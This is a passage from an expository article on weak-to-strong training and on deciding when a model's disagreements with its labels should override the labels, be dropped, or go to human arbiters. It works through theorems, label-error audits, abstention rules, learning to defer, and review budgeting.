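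It is harder to get an answer that the labels haven't influenced. One option is to train two copies of the student, each on half of the data, and have each copy answer the cases it didn't train on. One of the agents' methods in Wen and colleagues' experiment refines labels this way. But if the supervisor's errors follow a pattern, both halves contain it, and both copies may learn it. Another option is to ask the strong model before it has trained on any weak labels, but in the production test such answers were too weak to be useful.

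None of the experiments above sent the disputed labels to a person. EleutherAI's researchers came close to producing a list of such labels when they trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activity. Before training the student, they removed the labels that these classifiers disputed most strongly, usually the top 10%. The results were worse than with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Nobody reviewed the removed labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many were wrong. Physicians did review disputed labels in the MedCalc-Bench audit, but those disputes came from a separate model, not from a student's training.

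## Does a disagreement show which side is right?

When a model and its supervisor give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Under strict assumptions, a model's disagreements with its supervisor are provably improvements on average. Without those assumptions, someone has to find out the true answer in at least some cases.

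### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse students that learn numerical answers from weak labels. They call the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels the misfit. Their theorem is:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Measured by average squared distance from the true answers, the student's error after training is lower than its supervisor's by at least as much as the two still disagree.

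The theorem assumes that the student finds the closest fit to the labels, by squared error, among the rules it can represent. These rules must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds, for example, when developers retrain only the last layer of a network. The student must also be able to represent the correct rule.

Suppose a student can price houses only at a fixed rate times their size. The supervisor labels a house of size 1 with a price of 4 and a house of size 2 with a price of 3. The rate that best fits these labels is 2.

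| | Small house | Large house | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True price | 1 | 2 | |
| Supervisor's label | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Student's answer | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

The misfit is also 2.5, exactly the student's improvement. Pythagoras' theorem explains why they match. Each pair of prices can be plotted as a point on a graph. The pairs the student can produce lie on a straight line, which includes the true prices but not the supervisor's labels. The student's answer is the point on the line nearest the labels, so the path from the labels to that answer meets the line at a right angle. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore the squared distance from the labels to the answer plus the squared distance from the answer to the truth. If the convex set has edges, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and then the student gains more than the misfit.

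The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't show which side is right in a particular disagreement. On the large house, the supervisor's 3 is closer to the true price than the student's 4.

It also fails if the student can't represent the truth. Suppose the true prices are 4 and 3, because the small house is in a better area. The labels, the student's answers and the misfit are the same as before, but now the supervisor is exactly right and the misfit is entirely the student's error. Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker version for students that can get close to the truth, with an allowance that grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve. If the allowance is larger than the misfit, the student may be worse than its supervisor.

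In simulations, the gain was nearly equal to the misfit. When the researchers had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss instead. The same reversal happened without a swap when they gave both models much less pretraining data, because the larger model then learned a poorer representation of the problem than the smaller one. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's disagreements are improvements just because the model is larger.

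### One disagreement with opposite results

Li and Cai show that the size of a disagreement can be uninformative about who is right. They describe two situations with the same unlabelled data, supervisor and student, but different true answers.

Each case has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 at random. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so its closest fit is 2u + z. The two answers differ by v, so the misfit is 1 in both situations.

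| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain over the supervisor | −1 | +3 |

The features are independent, so the average square of a sum of them is the sum of the squared coefficients. In situation A, the supervisor's error (its answer minus the true answer) is 1.5u + z, which has an average square of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student's error is 1.5u + z − v, which has an average square of 3.25 + 1 = 4.25.

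In situation A the supervisor is right about v, so the student loses correct information by leaving it out. In situation B the supervisor has the sign of v backwards, and leaving it out removes an error. For a student of this kind, the general formula is:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (true answer × the part of the label that the student left out)

The part left out here is v. The true answer times v averages 1 in situation A and −1 in situation B, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in A and 1 + 2 = 3 in B.

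A developer can measure the misfit without knowing any true answers, but needs them to measure the other term. Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help, because those cases look identical in both situations. Li and Cai prove that, without trusted labels, any method of judging whether the student has improved will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

### What a small number of trusted labels can settle

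The missing quantity is a single average, so a sample can estimate it. In this example, one error-free label is enough to tell the two situations apart, because the true answer times v is always positive in situation A (0.5 or 1.5) and always negative in situation B.

Real problems have noisy labels and more than two possibilities. The number of trusted labels needed then depends on the noise and on how far the gain is from zero, and halving the gain roughly quadruples the number. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 trusted labels were enough to tell gains from losses 90% of the time. This number stayed the same whether there were 2 comparisons or 256, as long as they all depended on the same missing quantity. When each comparison depended on a different one, the number rose from 175 to 749. These figures come from synthetic data and a simple kind of student, so they aren't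 a guide to how many labels a real project would need.

The same reasoning applies when people review disputes. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the model was right in 1,500 of the 2,000 disputes. Reviewers who checked a random 100 disputes would find the model right in about 75, give or take eight or nine. That would be good evidence that the model is usually right in this batch, but it wouldn't show which 500 disputes the model got wrong.

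A small random sample can also miss a rare type of case. The reviewers have to be more reliable than the original supervisor, because if they share its misconceptions, they will confirm its mistakes no matter how many disputes they check.

### How often the model has been right

Researchers have reviewed disputed labels in many datasets. The results vary widely, partly because they chose the disputes in different ways.

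*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), an influential early audit, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. For each dataset, the researchers trained or reused a model to predict the labels, then used an algorithm to flag the items whose labels looked least plausible given the predictions. Five crowdworkers judged each flagged item, or each item in a random sample of those flagged for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips.

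A wrong label doesn't mean that the model was right. Of the 5,440 photographs flagged in ImageNet, a large image collection, 2,916 had wrong labels by this measure. A majority of workers chose the model's label for only 1,428 of these. For the other 1,488, they thought that both labels fitted or that neither did, or they didn't agree. Workers upheld the original label in 2,524 cases, more often than they chose the model's.

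Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, ran a similar test with language models, which judged whether a text was consistent with its source. The researchers averaged the answers of four models, including GPT-4, on 160 cases from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers then re-judged every disputed case, whatever the models' confidence, without seeing either the original label or the models' answer. The two agreed with each other on about 76% of cases at first and 93% after discussion.

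| Type of text | Cases disputed | Labels found wrong | Disputes in which the models were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two because the labels are yes-or-no, so the models were right whenever a disputed label was wrong. Overall, they were right in about 46% of disputes, so overriding every disputed label would have made the datasets slightly worse. When their confidence was above 95%, they were right in more than two-thirds of disputes.

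These models are now old, and some newer audits favour the model much more strongly. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, described earlier, very few of the apparent model errors were real. But the physicists could see both the model's answer and the reference solution, which may have influenced them. Many of the remaining cases were also faulty questions rather than clear wins for the model. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, so the model and the reference can disagree without either having made a mistake.

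Harder questions can leave more disputes unresolved. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that verifies AI-written solutions. Nine of the answers it certified differed from the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. A panel of four AI models consistently sided with the certified answer in two of these cases and with the key in one. The other six remained ambiguous. This is weak evidence for either side because there were few cases and the judges were language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

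Other results are less favourable to models. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 records on which a model and the annotators disagreed. Many of the annotators' labels were wrong, but most of the disagreements were due to the model's mistakes. But a high rate of disagreement doesn't show that a model is less accurate than people. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues asked models to mark specific passages, such as errors in a translation. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, yet made errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers.

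The most informative audits check every item, not only the disputed ones. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Two reviewers trained in logic checked 375 items without seeing any model's output, and found about 42% of the formulas wrong in each dataset. Language models separately judged the original formulas. Gemma, an open model from Google, rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in one dataset, so its rejections there were strong evidence of an error.

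The share of disagreements in which the model is right depends on the task, the model, the quality of the original labels and how the researchers picked the cases. These studies therefore don't support a general rule, and a developer who wants to know the share for a new dataset has to measure it on that dataset.

### Errors that produce no dispute

Most of these audits checked only disputed cases and assumed the rest were correct. The argument-classification study speculates that labellers and models are rarely or never both wrong about the same case, since the cases they agree on are probably easier. That guess is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but much less safe if they tend to make the same mistakes.

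In the example of 10,000 cases, the supervisor's accuracy of 80% and the model's accuracy of 90% don't determine how many errors they share.

| Overlap in errors | Disputes | Model right in disputes | Agreed cases that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors are unrelated | 2,600 | 69% | 200 of 7,400 (2.7%) |
| Some overlap, as in the original example | 2,000 | 75% | 500 of 8,000 (6.3%) |
| The supervisor shares all of the model's errors | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 of 9,000 (11.1%) |

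As the overlap grows, the model is right in a larger share of disagreements, but more errors go unnoticed. In the last row, an arbiter would uphold every flag. The developer might conclude that the model is almost never wrong, even though it is wrong on 1,000 cases it never flagged.

Goel and colleagues measured this kind of overlap between language models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

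similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For firm yes-or-no answers, the expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. In the original example, the expected agreement is 74% and the observed agreement is 80%, so the similarity is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

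The researchers applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Later studies also found that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Agreement from another model was therefore poor evidence that an answer was right.

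Faulty answer keys could create some of this apparent overlap, because models that give the same correct answer would all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. The models' errors on the same questions were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect reference answers made little difference.

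These results matter most when the supervisor is a model. Its mistakes may overlap heavily with those of the model it supervises, so few of them would lead to a dispute. Similarity also limits what the supervised model can learn. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two models' mistakes differed more. The weaker model's labels contained some information that the stronger model lacked, and the stronger model learned part of it.

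People may be more independent supervisors than other models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. But these figures compare models with models and people with people. The overlap between a model's errors and its human supervisor's could be higher, since models learn from human writing and labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger models matched the original wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often.

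Reviewing only disputed answers can miss many faulty questions. In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues' physicists checked all 50 questions in one benchmark, whether or not the model's answer had matched the reference, and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on about 20 questions in an average attempt, so a review of those alone would have missed at least ten of the faulty ones. Some of the faults were missing conventions or assumptions, which a model can guess correctly and so still match the reference.

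In some settings, the fact that a model does not flag a label can still be good evidence that the label is correct. Gemma accepted about half of the logic formulas that Brunello and colleagues gave it, and more than 97% of the accepted formulas were correct. The researchers knew this only because their reviewers had also checked the formulas that the model accepted. They recommend checking a small sample in the same way before relying on a new model or dataset.

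## When should the model decide, abstain or ask a human?

A disagreement doesn't show which side is right, but a developer still has to decide what happens to the disputed case. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best choice depends on who is right most often in such cases.

### The break-even rule

In the example with 10,000 cases, the supervisor and the model agree on 8,000 and are right on 7,500 of those. Nothing the developer does with the other 2,000 changes that number. Let m be the share of disputes in which the model is right, and q the share that an arbiter decides correctly. Then:

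correct answers with overriding = 7,500 + 2,000 × m

correct answers with arbitration = 7,500 + 2,000 × q

Arbitration therefore beats overriding only if q is greater than m, which is 0.75 in this example.

| What happens to the disputes | Cases answered | Correct answers | Share correct | Reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model copies the label | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 0 |
| Model overrides the label | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 0 |
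| Arbiter decides, 60% accurate | 10,000 | 8,700 | 87% | 2,000 |
| Arbiter decides, 75% accurate | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Arbiter decides, 90% accurate | 10,000 | 9,300 | 93% | 2,000 |
| Developer drops the case | 8,000 | 7,500 | 93.75% | 0 |

An arbiter who is right 60% of the time does better than copying the human labels but worse than overriding them. At 75%, the arbiter's 2,000 reviews produce only as many correct answers as overriding, but they leave a record of each decision. At 90%, they produce 300 more correct answers than overriding, or one for every six or seven reviews.

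The value of asking a human depends on their accuracy on disputed cases, which can be much lower than their overall accuracy. The supervisor in this example is right on 80% of all cases but only 25% of disputed ones. If the supervisor arbitrated and repeated their original judgements, 8,000 answers would be correct, the same as if the model had copied the supervisor's labels. To do better, an arbiter needs something the supervisor lacked the first time, such as more time, more knowledge or the model's reasons.

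The model's accuracy also falls, from 90% overall to 75% on disputes. A confidence score the model produces without seeing the label will therefore tend to be too high when the supervisor disagrees.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

Dropping the disputed cases gives the highest share of correct answers in the table but leaves 2,000 cases unanswered. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missing answer is compared with a wrong one.

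The standard rule for when to abstain goes back to Chow (1957), who studied machines that read printed characters and weighted their errors, rejections and correct readings separately. In the rule's simplest modern form, an error carries a penalty of 1, an abstention a penalty of c, and a correct answer no penalty. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected penalty is 1 − p, so the model should answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − c.

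If the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so a method only has to determine whether each case is above the threshold.

The same reasoning extends to arbitration. If a review costs r, measured in the same units, the expected cost of one dispute is:

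- overriding: 1 − m
- abstaining: c
- asking an arbiter: (1 − q) + r

In the example, overriding has an expected loss of 0.25 per dispute. Abstaining has a lower loss, c = 0.2. Using an arbiter who is right 90% of the time lowers the loss to 0.15, including 0.05 for each review. If each review added 0.12 instead, the loss from arbitration would be 0.22, and abstaining would be best. These figures change if wrongly overriding a supervisor does more harm than wrongly deferring to one.

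Chow's rule can also be used to score language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. At exactly 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as from abstaining.

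*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer.

A language model may also apply a threshold that nobody chose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B was not told when to abstain, and it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. By Chow's rule, that threshold makes sense only if an abstention is about 61% as bad as an error. When the researchers specified a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight and abstained somewhat too often.

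### Coverage and error

Researchers call a system that answers some cases and withholds the rest a selective predictor. They describe it with two numbers:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Overriding every disputed label in the example gives 100% coverage and 10% risk. Dropping the disputes gives 80% coverage and 6.25% risk. Varying the threshold produces a curve of such pairs. A developer can then set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the first approach the bounded-improvement model and the second the bounded-abstention model.

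A single score can hide the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong and about 5% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

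The way a system measures confidence can greatly affect how many questions it can answer at a given level of risk. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two measures for a seven-billion-parameter model on a set of science questions. One was the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, and the other came from having the model check the answer. With risk kept at 10%, the model could answer fewer than 1% of the questions using the first measure and 46% using the second. The gains were much smaller on a test of common misconceptions.

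Disagreement can be the signal to abstain, as when the developer drops every disputed case. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model to decide which of the first model's answers to withhold. On a broad test of knowledge, accuracy approached 100% when the system kept only the 20% of answers with the least disagreement. The first model's own uncertainty was a much weaker guide.

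Developers can also train a model to abstain, but this can leave it with a fixed tolerance for error. TruthRL, one such method, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering scores better on average than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed.

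Training a model to abstain also did little to improve its choice of which answers to withhold. On average, the original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined by applying a threshold to a good confidence measure. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model only for accuracy and applied the threshold afterwards. At the same coverage, this model's risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, although it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

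An external threshold is useful for handling disputes because the developer can change it when the supervisor improves or reviews become cheaper. It may also be possible to build this control into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train a model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user states.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, no matter who takes over the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on a form that lacks pigment. Chow's rule might have the model pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should answer. The model should also pass the doctor cases on which it is fairly reliable if the doctor is more reliable.

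Learning to defer, a method from Madras and colleagues, trains a model to minimise the errors of the whole system. Earlier methods apply a fixed penalty each time the model passes on a case, whereas learning to defer uses the loss from the human's decision on that case. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that when all errors are equally bad, the best possible rule is for the model to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right on the case as the model's best answer is. This applies the break-even rule to one case at a time. If asking the human has a downside, such as delay, the human's advantage must be large enough to outweigh it.

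Applying the rule case by case can make an arbiter useful even when it is no more accurate than the model on average. Suppose the model is right in 95% of one group of 1,000 disputes and 55% of another, for an average of 75%, while an arbiter is right in 75% of each group. Sending every dispute to the arbiter gives 9,000 correct answers, the same as overriding every label. Letting the model decide the first group and the arbiter the second gives 9,200 (7,500 from undisputed cases + 950 + 750) and requires 1,000 reviews instead of 2,000.

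Madras and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation using real data on patients and criminal defendants. Their simulated human had information the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions on one group of people, such as younger defendants, which made it less accurate than the model overall. The best combined systems were still more accurate than the human or the model alone, because the model deferred more often on the group where the human was reliable.

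To apply such a rule, a system has to estimate how likely the human is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. For each training case, the loss rewards a high probability on the true answer and, if the expert got the case right, on "defer" as well. A variant drops the reward for the true answer when the expert is right, so a model with limited capacity can focus on the cases the expert gets wrong. In simulations with simple models, this variant was about 6 percentage points more accurate than training the model separately and then comparing its confidence with the expert's. The original version did no better than separate training.

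They also tested the method on small photographs that crowdworkers had labelled. A simulated typical worker was right on 95.2% of the images, and the combined system on 96.3%. The model kept 52% of the images and was right on 99.2% of those. The worker must therefore have been right on about 93% of the images the model handed over. This is slightly below the worker's overall accuracy, so cases that are hard for a model can be hard for people too.

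Learning to defer has three limits that matter for disputes:

- It needs training cases with both the human's answer and the true one, and true answers are scarce when supervision is weak.
- It assumes that people are equally accurate whichever cases they receive. In the user study for *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever type of case made up most of their workload. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch wrongly. If this also applies to flags, an arbiter who has upheld many in a row may start rejecting valid ones.
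- It gives the whole decision to one side. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case in which the human and the model each have half of the relevant information. Each is right half the time, so the system is too, however it divides the cases. A predictor with both pieces of information does better. A flag that includes the model's reasons could give an arbiter this advantage.

In ordinary learning to defer, the human answers only the cases that the model hands over. When the model disputes a label, the supervisor has already answered, so deferring to the supervisor means keeping the existing label and takes no extra work. Asking an arbiter is a separate option that does take extra work and has its own accuracy.

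### Using the model's own labels selectively

Two recent methods apply these ideas to training on weak labels. The selective method that Lang and colleagues developed has the strong model replace some of its supervisor's labels with its own. It works as follows:

1. The strong model answers science questions from a dataset called ARC, for which the true answers are available. The researchers mark each question as "known" if the model gets it right and "unknown" if it doesn't.
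2. They train the model to predict this mark from the question. The prediction is called P(IK), the "probability that I know".
3. For each new question, the model predicts P(IK). If it is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, after a small adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that similar questions tend to have similar labels:

adjusted label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels in the batch

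The average uses the model's own labels for the questions it probably knows, and gives more weight to questions that the model represents in a similar way.

With the weaker supervisor, GPT-2, Lang and colleagues report PGRs of 0.65 on science questions, 0.15 on BoolQ and 0.35 on CosmosQA, the highest of any method they tested. The method also did best with the better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, though on BoolQ it beat one other method by less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

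An additional test with Qwen-1.8B helps explain the gains. The researchers trained the P(IK) classifier alongside the student but didn't use it to choose labels:

| Dataset | Plain training | Classifier trained but not used | Full method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SciQ | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Training the classifier accounted for about a third to three-quarters of the improvement, perhaps because the model learned from the extra questions with true answers. The rest came from choosing and adjusting the labels.

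P(IK) estimates only the strong model's chance of answering correctly, so the method is closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer. The threshold stayed at 0.8 for both supervisors, although GPT-2 was right on about 65% of cases and Qwen-1.8B on about 80%. Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the threshold for overriding the better supervisor should be higher.

The classifier also became less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers measured how often it gave a higher P(IK) to a question the model knew than to one it didn't, where guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the classifier did this 89% of the time on the other science questions and about 80% of the time on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On school mathematics problems it did so only 48% of the time, so a high P(IK) there gave no reason to prefer the model's answer.

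### Keeping only trusted weak labels

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) try to predict when a weak teacher model is right. A small network, the trust function, reads the teacher's internal activations at the last word or symbol of its answer and estimates the probability that the label is correct. They train this network on a dataset with true answers, then apply it to new cases and keep only the labels with the highest scores. The strong student model trains only on these labels.

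They measure success by recovery, which differs from PGR because it starts from the student's accuracy before training rather than the teacher's:

recovery = (accuracy after weak training − accuracy before training) / (accuracy after training on true labels − accuracy before training)

The table shows the range of results across teachers and students. The baseline used the same number of weak labels without selecting them for reliability.

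| Task | Recovery without trust filtering | Recovery with trust filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| World knowledge | 12–91% | 93–114% |
| Mathematics (Qwen models) | 73–85% | 89–93% |
| Chess puzzles | 70–96% | 76–110% |

Recovery can exceed 100% because the filter changes which examples the student sees. In chess, it favoured easier puzzles, and the smaller students seemed to benefit from starting with them. A chess engine also rated some of the "wrong" moves the filter kept as better than the official answers. When the researchers replaced those moves with the official ones, the students did slightly worse.

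The filter can discard a large share of the data. In one test, the researchers set a threshold to keep the error rate among retained labels below 10%. It met this target but kept only 16% of the labels.

Trust functions also depend on the format of the task. One trained on a broad set of multiple-choice questions ranked a correct label above a wrong one 92% of the time on other multiple-choice tests. One trained on chess puzzles did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, little better than guessing. A developer therefore needs true answers for some cases in the same format as the new task.

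A developer can't read a human supervisor's internal activations, but could instead try to predict the supervisor's errors from the input. In the photograph experiment, Mozannar and Sontag trained a network to predict from the image alone whether a person would label it wrongly. Such a network might identify the kinds of cases on which a human supervisor is unreliable, but it would miss errors whose cause isn't in the image, such as a moment of inattention.

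### What an arbiter could add

Neither method refers doubtful labels to a human. Lang and colleagues' method silently overrides the supervisor's label when the model seems able to answer correctly, and otherwise keeps that label, which may be wrong. Trust functions discard labels that seem unreliable, so the student loses whatever it might have learned from those cases.

An arbiter could recover some of the discarded cases. In the running example, dropping every dispute leaves 8,000 training labels, of which 93.75% are correct. An arbiter who is right on 90% of disputes would produce 10,000 labels, of which 93% are correct. The labels are slightly less accurate overall, but they now include the disputed cases, and the student may learn more from those than from more easy examples. Neither experiment tested this, so it isn't clear when the extra cases would be worth the extra errors.

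The arbiter's decisions could also help train the classifiers. In chess, a trust function trained on 1,000 puzzles with true answers ranked a correct label above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on 50,000. A few thousand decisions from a reliable arbiter might be enough for a useful classifier on a new type of task. But disputed cases aren't typical, so the arbiter would also need to review some cases where the model and the supervisor agree.

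Sending the arbiter only the cases where the classifier has low confidence would miss the classifier's most confident errors. On the mathematics problems, Lang and colleagues' classifier could give a high score to a wrong answer, which would then replace a correct label without review. To find such errors, the arbiter would also have to check a random sample of the labels that the model overrides with high confidence.

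## Which disputes should go to people when review time is limited?

Reviewers may not have time to check all 2,000 disputes in the running example. A developer can use the break-even rule to judge whether an arbiter would do better than the model on a given case. If time is short, the developer also has to rank the cases so that the reviews correct as many errors as possible.

### The value of a review

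Suppose that in a yes-or-no dispute the model has a probability p of being right. The supervisor then has a probability 1 − p. Without a review, the developer's best choice is the likelier side. If an arbiter would decide the case correctly with probability q, and a review costs r on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1, then:

value of a review = q − max(p, 1 − p) − r

Here max(p, 1 − p) means the larger of the two probabilities.

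In the example, the model is right in 1,500 of the 2,000 disputes, but it may not be equally reliable on all of them. Suppose the disputes fall into the groups below, and the arbiter is right 90% of the time in each. The last column leaves out the cost of the review.

| Disputes | Model right | Likelier side | Correct without review | Gain per review |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 95% | Model | 950 | −0.05 |
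| 600 | 65% | Model | 390 | +0.25 |
| 400 | 40% | Supervisor | 240 | +0.30 |

If the developer takes the side more likely to be right in each group, 1,580 answers are correct without any reviews. That is 80 more than the model gets by overriding every label, because the developer keeps the supervisor's labels in the last group.

If the budget allows 500 reviews, reviewing all 400 disputes in the last group and 100 in the middle one adds the most correct answers. The last group adds 400 × 0.30 = 120 and the middle one adds 100 × 0.25 = 25.

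| Reviews | Disputes reviewed | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | None | 1,580 |
| 500 | A random selection | About 1,635 |
| 500 | Those with the highest value | 1,725 |
| 1,000 | The 600 and the 400 | 1,850 |
| 2,000 | All | 1,800 |

Random reviews add only about 55 correct answers, because half of the reviews fall on disputes where the arbiter is less reliable than the model. For the same reason, reviewing every dispute is worse than reviewing only the 1,000 less certain ones. Reviewing the other 1,000 reduces the number of correct answers among them from 950 to 900, so it would do harm even if review time were unlimited.

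Ranking disputes by the model's chance of being wrong can give a different order. A group of disputes in which the model was right only 5% of the time would rank first. But the supervisor would be right in the other 95%, so sending them to an arbiter who is right 90% of the time would make the results worse. The arbiter's accuracy can also vary. If the arbiter were right on only 60% of the 400 hardest disputes, reviewing them would add nothing, and the 600 should come first.

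*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error does and whether a reviewer can fix it. When only 20% of outputs could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on a second measure, but this depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

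### Finding the uncertain disputes

The ranking above used the true accuracy in each group, which a developer has to estimate. Developers usually start with the model's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, the model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Models are often more confident than they are accurate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions that combined text and images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 points, and the largest gap was almost 60 points.

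An overconfident model may still rank its answers usefully, but the ranking isn't enough to calculate the value of a review. The developer also needs to know where p falls below 50%, because the supervisor is then more likely to be right, and where p rises above the arbiter's accuracy, because reviews then stop helping. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) therefore advises checking calibration before choosing a threshold. For disputes, this check has to use disputed cases, because the model is less accurate on them than it is overall.

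Confident errors are the most damaging kind of miscalibration. Suppose the model also reports 95% confidence on the group of 600, although it is right on only 65% of them. The developer could not distinguish those disputes from the 1,000 easy ones, so they would stop after reviewing the other 400 and end up with 1,700 correct answers instead of 1,850. A random check of 100 of the 1,600 apparently safe disputes would find the model right on about 84, too few to be consistent with 95% accuracy. Keeping part of the review budget for disputes ranked last is therefore worthwhile.

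Some systems can pick out the cases that need a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data that chooses between a quick model, a reasoning model and human review. It sent 305 of 1,405 test cases to people. The two models were right on only 40% and 34% of those, compared with 75–80% of the rest. Even choosing the better model every time would have given only 79.1% accuracy, because both models were wrong on the other 20.9% of cases.

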